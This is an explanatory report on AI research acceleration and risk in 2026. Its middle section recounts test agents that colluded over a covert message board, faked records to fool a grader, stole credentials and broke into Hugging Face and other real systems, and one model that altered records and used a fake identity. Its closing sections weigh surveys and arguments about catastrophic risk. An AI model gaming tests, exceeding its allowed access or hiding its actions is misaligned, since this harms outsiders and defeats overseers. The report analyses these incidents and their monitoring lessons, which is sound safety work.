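METR was well placed to test such claims and had already done so in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that revealed little, and it did not account for the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI had automated all of it.

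From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. Its report, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Allowing for other sources of error, METR thought the true figure could be between 1.3 and 3.

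In September, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document published with the model, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the blogger TheZvi. The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

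METR was confident that Anthropic's speedup had not come from the computing power it used for training, which had not been growing any faster than before. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, which would mean that without AI, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the details could help others go faster. That is a reasonable motive for a company worried about a race, but a company guarding its trade secrets could give the same reason. METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers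 tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Even so, this is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up AI research, and it makes one of the sceptics' objections hard to maintain. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the labs, dismissed Anthropic's earlier claims in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*, writing that the company had shown only faster coding under human control. People still control the research, but METR found that the models were also improving faster.

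Doubling the pace of AI progress doesn't necessarily make it self-sustaining. If Claude's contribution stopped growing, Anthropic could continue at twice its old speed without getting any faster. Showing that the loop sustains itself would require progress to accelerate while staff and computing stayed constant, and the labs are expanding both. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

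### What could stop it

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that quickly picks the apples on an orchard's low branches, while someone with a ladder still has to pick the rest. If agents are like this, a lab that starts using them gets only a short burst of progress.

In July, METR published a test of AI models on a real research problem. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, people had made 82 improvements that together cut the training time by a factor of 33. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 to spend, and they made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. These models were older than the ones speeding up Anthropic's work in October, so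 the result may already be out of date.

Computing power for experiments may be another limit. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing those chips would spend most of their time waiting, unless they could learn more from each experiment. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four labs from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, consider the findings inconclusive. A lab could settle the question by giving some teams more researchers and others more chips, but the experiment would be expensive.

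Some better algorithms help only very large models. If labs stopped adding computing power, AI researchers might keep discovering such algorithms but lack the machines to benefit from them.

Even if AI does begin to improve itself rapidly, it might do so only in some abilities. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. A lab could build systems that are extraordinarily good at improving their own test scores but still mediocre at judging whether an insurance customer is telling the truth. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) therefore disputes the common assumption that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates its own research. METR's estimate can't show whether the gains would extend to abilities that are harder to check, because it covers only well-specified tasks.

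The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that mathematics looked out of reach until recently. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 they were solving famous open problems. He thinks AI research rewards the same persistence as mathematics, and that models will improve at it in the same way. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has accelerated but point out that each further gain has taken more resources, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find.

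METR saw no obstacle in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has no confidence in that conclusion, because it changed its mind about the possible obstacles several times during the review. Since r is so uncertain, and nobody outside the labs can see most of the data, being sure that the loop will explode, or that it won't, goes beyond what METR could conclude after 11 weeks inside Anthropic.

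### When nobody can switch it off

The economist Noah Smith summarised the debate over an intelligence explosion in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, but he has come to doubt that it is the right debate to have. AI that keeps improving at its present rate could transform society without such an explosion. People who worry about dependence on AI start from the same premise.

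*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or any sudden advance. Ordinary people have influence, even when nobody in charge cares about them, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes cheaper and better at most of what people do, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Organisations that keep people in charge will be outcompeted by those that don't. The effects would also reinforce one another, since firms that prospered with few workers could use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

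A firm could come to depend on an AI system through steps that each look sensible to the person taking them. Suppose an insurer lets a model settle claims and, over several years, lets its claims staff go. Managers could still turn the model off, but nobody left at the firm would know how to do the work, and rivals would take its customers while it rebuilt its staff. If hospitals and repair shops had by then built systems that deal only with other AI systems, the insurer could not go back even with a full staff. This could happen even if the model never misbehaved, so testing it at the lab would not reveal the problem.

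This dependence would begin with firms embedding AI to keep up with competitors, whatever their owners thought about society's long-term future. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that because there would be no single culprit or event to guard against, much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people who lose their jobs can still meet their needs.

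Dependence on this scale doesn't exist yet. Most firms still use AI so lightly that they could switch it off this week and manage. Anthropic would find it much harder. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on its main internal platform at any moment. They made more than a billion decisions that month, checked by automated monitors that flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which about 50 reached a person. The company could turn the agents off, but it couldn't replace them with people and keep up with its competitors.

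Depending on something we can't switch off doesn't necessarily mean we have lost control to it. A city without electricity would be in serious trouble within days, yet nobody thinks the power grid has taken over. Useful things usually make people dependent on them. But AI, unlike the grid, could decide whose claim to pay or whom to hire. The people making those decisions have had to live among those affected by them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing that connection, which no earlier technology threatened so broadly.

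Arvind Narayanan replies differently, pointing to how slowly institutions change. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no achievement in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also thinks people can decide which work to keep for themselves, and warns of a stronger political backlash if they simply give way. Slow change leaves time to notice a problem, but it is less reassuring when the concern is gradual change, because a society can drift into dependence even over twenty years.

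Politics may be a better defence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. People who are losing their influence may well interrupt it while they still have some. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and lost livelihoods would probably provoke a much stronger reaction than new buildings did. But people would have to protest while institutions still need them, and gradual disempowerment implies that they lose the power to object as their grievances grow.

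## What did the security incidents of 2026 show?

By early August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had each disclosed that agents they were testing had targeted outsiders. What happened is largely undisputed, but people disagree about whether it shows that capable agents are dangerous or that their testers were careless.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to learn what a model could do if misused, so it had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have cut them off from the internet and from one another, but they shared one service, which supplied software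 packages.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks can't be done because the flaw doesn't lead to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. Late the next evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used the package service to leave a note asking for ideas. Other agents found it and answered. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board by 13 July and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to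 be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use, but with more safeguards.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task, and they could have submitted their flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected a grader to check their records and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI's version made no such check.

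The agents organised themselves, with one handing out hundreds of assignments. Others worked on falsifying their own records, and METR found faked entries, all of them small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but might teach the others something about the grader. One that still had a large budget hesitated, then agreed, writing "Sacrifice rational."

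The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold useful data, such as records of earlier attempts at the tests. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the web, and the break-in began the next day. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours quickly joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

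Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents had meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach. OpenAI made its role public the next day.

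OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since 12 May, and an internal team saw some of this activity later that month. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board, but the staff decided the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board. The leaders responsible for the response had not understood what the messages meant. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and a new board appeared the next day.

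### Why the agents did it

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal answers. It used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, 89 were looking for solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several reasons). OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers, calling it a primary driver. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test and had no grudge against Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

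But the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that decided it was allowed. A few refused to take part. One acknowledged the limit but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Another asked the board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. A fellow agent vetoed the email as social engineering, although METR thinks the agent that vetoed it probably took part in the break-in. In roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

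The evidence about why the models acted is weaker than the evidence about what they did, because it comes from their chains of thought, which can leave out what caused an action. The transcripts were also far too long for people to read. During six days at OpenAI, METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol was one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out.

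OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, excluding everything after 13 July, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The company could remove confidential information too, though METR says that, apart from the cuts it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Claude was online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment.

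Each of the three incidents involved a different model. Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but found a real one with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on.

Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

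The third model, which was unreleased, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it identified the target as real. Anthropic reached two of the three victims before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the attack.

AISI's incident took place from 25 to 28 July, shortly before Anthropic published its account. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled some safeguards. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 used a fake identity to try to get malicious code accepted by a software project's maintainer, who rejected it. When people questioned its actions, Mythos 5 altered earlier records and considered returning under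 another name, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*.

| Date (2026) | Developer | Setting | Known harm | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Internal hacking test, meant to be offline | Stolen credentials, private data and code at Hugging Face | 8 days after the attack ended |
| April onwards | Anthropic | Hacking tests in a partner's environment, online by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations; malicious software ran on 15 systems | At least three months for the earliest |
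| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI models, tested by AISI | Hacking test, online by design | None known | No more than 8 days after the tests ended |

Agents took unsanctioned action in about one run in 12 at AISI and broke into real systems in one run in 23,500 at Anthropic. The figures are not comparable, because AISI counted lesser offences and gave its agents free access to the internet. Neither figure is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

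### Dangerous agents or careless testers?

Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as an early, mild example of a much worse catastrophe, in which a more capable swarm would use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks blaming one company would be a mistake, and he wants every frontier lab to act as if the attack had happened to it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

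Others see a familiar kind of corporate failure. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the advisory firm IANS, points to gaps in monitoring and governance. Alberto, of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, sums up this view as "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", though he does not choose between it and the idea that the technology is uncontrollable. If negligence is the explanation, the remedies are also familiar: companies should isolate their test machines, monitor them, stop a run when an alarm goes off, and pay for any damage.

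The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the attack has lent urgency to rules that would protect the leading labs from competition. It also questions METR's independence because METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. These ties are a reason to read METR's report carefully, but OpenAI's own report describes the same attack. The law firm Pinsent Masons mentions a suspicion that the labs staged the incidents to advertise their models. This is hard to believe because Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI knew it was involved, and AISI has no models to sell.

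There is a lot of evidence for negligence. OpenAI already had a system that monitors chains of thought, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI had also given agents impossible tasks without teaching them to stop, so 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved. At Anthropic, the agents did not have to escape, because the connection to the internet was open.

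Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment (the harness is the software through which a model acts). Six weeks later, Amodei cited the same incidents as evidence that the problem extends across the industry. The two views are compatible, since Anthropic admits that the distinction between the two kinds of failure isn't sharp. But a company that sells models will probably find it easier to admit to a bad configuration than to a bad model. Anthropic's explanation fits the unreleased model fairly well, Mythos 5 to some extent, and Opus 4.7 badly, because Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company after identifying it as real.

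Negligence let the agents get out, but it doesn't fully explain why they tried. OpenAI trained its research model while agents could already exchange notes and reach the internet through the faulty package service. In a training run that contributed to the model, agents communicated in forbidden ways and probed the surrounding systems more and more often, and OpenAI says that training reinforced the probing. An ordinary security lapse had probably helped teach the model a habit. OpenAI could repair the service in a couple of days, but the model still had the habit, and its agents soon found another way to communicate. This is the best evidence for Amodei's view, though better security in May might have prevented it.

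The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs many agents. Suppose one unprotected agent in 100 would attack the systems around it, and normal safeguards cut that to one in 10,000. A company running 30,000 agents should still expect three to attack. Even one can matter, since the July message board grew out of a single agent's note. Monitoring might detect all three, but that helps only if someone acts on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff did not do in June.

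Liability has a similar limit. Fear of having to pay Hugging Face could make a lab more careful, but a large company that can afford that kind of loss could not cover the damage Amodei describes.

### What would settle it

All three organisations were running hacking tests. They had told the models to attack something and had removed safeguards that customers' models have. None of the incidents shows how an insurer's claims agent would behave. But impossible tasks are common in ordinary work. A claims agent might need a medical record that the hospital has lost, and the July attack gives some reason to ask whether the agent would report the problem or go looking in the hospital's computers.

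The number of cases is small. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two announcements in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report was a third, but the total also depends on who has looked for incidents. Anthropic's earliest incidents went unnoticed for months, and other labs may have similar records that they haven't searched.

The incidents don't show whether more advanced models behave better, either, since nobody had set up a controlled comparison. Anthropic cautiously noted that only its newest model stopped after identifying its target as real. But Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers more advanced than Opus 4.7, behaved far worse at AISI than most of the other models.

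The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would remove its causes. A lab could also repeat the impossible tasks after spelling out what is forbidden, letting agents report that a task is broken, restoring the usual safeguards, or making it obvious that an outside system is real. If such changes almost eliminated the attacks, and still did as models improved, negligence would be the better explanation. If agents acknowledged a clear ban and attacked anyway, or found a new route whenever the testers closed one, Amodei's fears would look much better founded.

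The evidence on whether clear instructions restrain agents is mixed. ExploitGym told agents to use only the intended flaw, but they went to great lengths to get round that rule. According to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, AISI said it had not explicitly told its agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet, and that its own design choices had partly enabled their behaviour. OpenAI, however, said the two actions by its model broke the test's instructions.

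Outsiders can't yet run the most informative version of this experiment, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the research model that led the attack. METR could not question it. At the end of July, Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts from Anthropic's three incidents and could run the models involved.

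## How many AI researchers share the fear, and why do others reject it?

About half of the AI researchers who answered the field's best-known survey saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the survey four times since 2016. The results show that the fear is common well outside the frontier labs, but they are a poor guide to the size of the danger.

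### The AI Impacts survey

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round of AI Impacts' survey. AI Impacts published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, long before the Hugging Face attack. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

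In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the probability at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

The same researchers were split on whether AI should slow down. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower, and 29% the current speed, but 72% wanted to expand safety research. They worried more about what people might do with AI than about AI acting by itself. Portfolio reports that 83% had substantial or extreme concern about false information such as deepfakes, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

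Their forecasts depended heavily on how the question was framed. The median respondent gave even odds that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 56-year gap suggests that many respondents were answering from impression rather than calculation.

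### What the 10% means

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. It isn't a measured frequency, like the share of houses that burn down each year, because nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI. It also doesn't show how far apart the answers are. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that a quarter of the respondents gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk a great deal. That is a good answer to anyone who treats the disagreement as a reason to do nothing, but it leaves open how much progress is worth giving up.

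The median can also change a lot when few people change their minds. Between 2023 and 2024 it doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%. Since 51% of answers were 10% or above, the median would have fallen below 10% if one respondent in 50 had chosen 5% instead of 10%.

The wording of the question also affects the estimates. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people how likely AI advances in general were to cause a catastrophe, and the median answer was 5%. It asked others about a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific danger seems to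 have raised the estimates. In the peer-reviewed paper on that round, which Korzekwa co-wrote, the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the version.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects more broadly that asking researchers for a probability of extinction promotes the idea. The question does prompt them to consider a possibility they might never have raised themselves, but they were free to answer zero.

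Nine in ten of the researchers invited didn't reply. If only 25% of them would have given a figure of at least 10%, the true share giving such a figure would be about 28%, not 51%. AI Impacts has some evidence against such a large bias. Its *FAQ* on the 2023 round explains that the invitation did not mention risk and that the project paid people to take part. Respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have produced that result. But the response rate was 15% that year and lower in 2024. Grace herself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and a reason to investigate, and they can't support much more than that.

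Individual researchers' estimates are even harder to compare because they refer to different events and periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from people who have worked at the labs. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton gave his on the BBC and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

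| Who | Estimate | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' respondents (median) | 10%, including severe disempowerment | No limit | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | A decade | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | A decade | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Not stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

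Hubinger's "more than 10%" is much more alarming than the survey's 10%, because it excludes disempowerment and covers only ten years.

### Other surveys, other answers

In 2025, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and let them name their own worries. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with AI Impacts' result, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about something that is already happening. According to AI Impacts, the London survey had a response rate of only 4%.

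*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks worried them most over the next five years. Each risk was chosen by fewer than 27% of them. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, followed by the centralisation of power, while 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities in AI itself.

In a more recent but much smaller poll, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, says more than half wanted to slow or stop them. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another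 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. With 103 respondents, chance alone could move these percentages by nearly ten points either way, and the difference from the 2024 survey is not reliable evidence of a trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to find out whose forecasts deserve trust. It questions a standing panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, and checks their answers as events unfold. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the expert's median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047. To count as AGI, AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical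 occupation.

The superforecasters also expected faster progress on software than the AI experts did. They thought AI would reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The experts said 2030, and the public said 2037.

The institute asked experts what share of their panel would say in 2030 that the "rapid" scenario came closest to the truth, as a correction in *Introducing LEAP* explains. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) misread the answer, 23%, as the chance that experts gave rapid progress by 2030. An expert who expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario could still be sure that most would choose another.

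### Why researchers disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers have read. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about arguments for taking catastrophe seriously. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. The arguments may persuade people who study them, but people who are already worried also have more reason to study them, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

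Researchers' views also vary with where they work. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier labs. Lab staff see unreleased models. They also work among colleagues who believe in rapid progress, and they own shares whose value depends on it. AI Impacts probably sampled too few lab staff, because it took addresses from venues where the labs now publish less.

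*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces academics' reluctance to speculate about AI to the bad reputation the field earned by promising too much before the "AI winters", periods when interest and funding collapsed. Researchers learned to value rigorous results and leave predictions to futurists. The author, an academic who once shared that reluctance, now thinks current systems are so capable that worrying about them takes little speculation.

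### AI as normal technology

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan gave the most developed case against the fear in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to be important in the way electricity was, over decades and under human control. An invention affects the world only after companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and institutions reorganise around them. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Even if models improve quickly, these later stages can go only as fast as people and institutions adapt.

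Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it can change. A highly capable claims model has no power over an insurer's money if it can only recommend payments. So firms can restrict a model's permissions, monitor it and build in ways to stop it, without waiting for anyone to solve alignment. They also want defences near the point where harm would happen. A model asked to write a persuasive email to a company's staff can't determine whether the request comes from a manager or a thief, but the company's mail system has more information.

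In 2026, business adoption was broad but shallow, and most firms found little effect on profit, which fits the first half of this argument well. The security incidents are a harder test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a lab, before any customer had the research model, so slow adoption gave no protection. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly answer that ordinary controls would have prevented the attack, but their position then depends on organisations using the controls they have, even when competitors are close behind.

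The strongest objection is that a lab automating its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals and insurers to reorganise. In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a statement of common ground with Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, which expects a much faster and more dangerous future. Both sides accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it soon. They disagree mostly about whether that could happen. The evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in 2026 makes it more plausible than it was when they wrote, but doesn't show that the speed-up will continue.

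### LeCun: the wrong kind of machine

Yann LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text contains too little of what people know about the world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large model. The child learns, for example, that a cup falls when someone pushes it off a table. LeCun wants systems that learn such things from video and other sensory data and use what they learn to plan.

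He has also argued that mistakes build up as a model writes. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has almost no chance. The argument's weak point is the word "irretrievably", because agents can now find and correct many of their own mistakes. If an agent corrected 99 of every 100 such mistakes, the effective rate would fall to 0.01%, and a 1,000-token answer would have about a 90% chance of being right.

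By late 2026, models were working for hours on software and producing new mathematics. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer could check. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that errors must ruin long reasoning. They are weaker evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world, because proving a theorem doesn't require dealing with physical objects.

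Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about current methods. In a survey of 475 people for a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scholarly society, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% still thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but most respondents also found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would become a major risk within five years. The two views are compatible, since an AI that can hack and do research could be dangerous without understanding physical objects such as cups. If the breakthrough comes from one of LeCun's designs, people will still have to control the resulting AI.

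LeCun sees no reason why an intelligent machine should want to dominate anyone, and he proposes building systems that pursue the objectives people give them within fixed limits. He is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring ambition with it. However, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, and they still took credentials and administrator control because these were useful, as instrumental convergence predicts. Only a working system could show whether LeCun's limits would hold better than ExploitGym's rules.

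### Marcus: too unreliable to fear?

Gary Marcus argues that language models imitate patterns in their training data and fail unpredictably on unfamiliar problems. He has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. He signed the 2023 letter in favour of a pause and supports regulation, though people often count him among those who dismiss the danger. He rejects the claim that models are close to general intelligence, and still did so in September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

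The measurements partly support him. When the Forecasting Research Institute began its spring survey in April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% success. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, could complete tasks of about 12 hours with 50% success. An insurer can't leave its claims department to a system that completes a day's work only half the time, impressive as that is. OpenAI likewise warned that the mathematical results without computer-checked proofs might contain errors.

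But unreliability protects people only when the system has to be right every time. An insurer needs nearly all its claims handled correctly, while an attacker needs only one break-in. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has a 99.4% chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts. Failure can also be dangerous in other ways. The agents in the July attack turned to Hugging Face when they could not do their tasks. Marcus's doubts therefore give people little reason to feel safe from models, though they are a reason not to give models important work.

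### Gebru and Bender: the harm is already here

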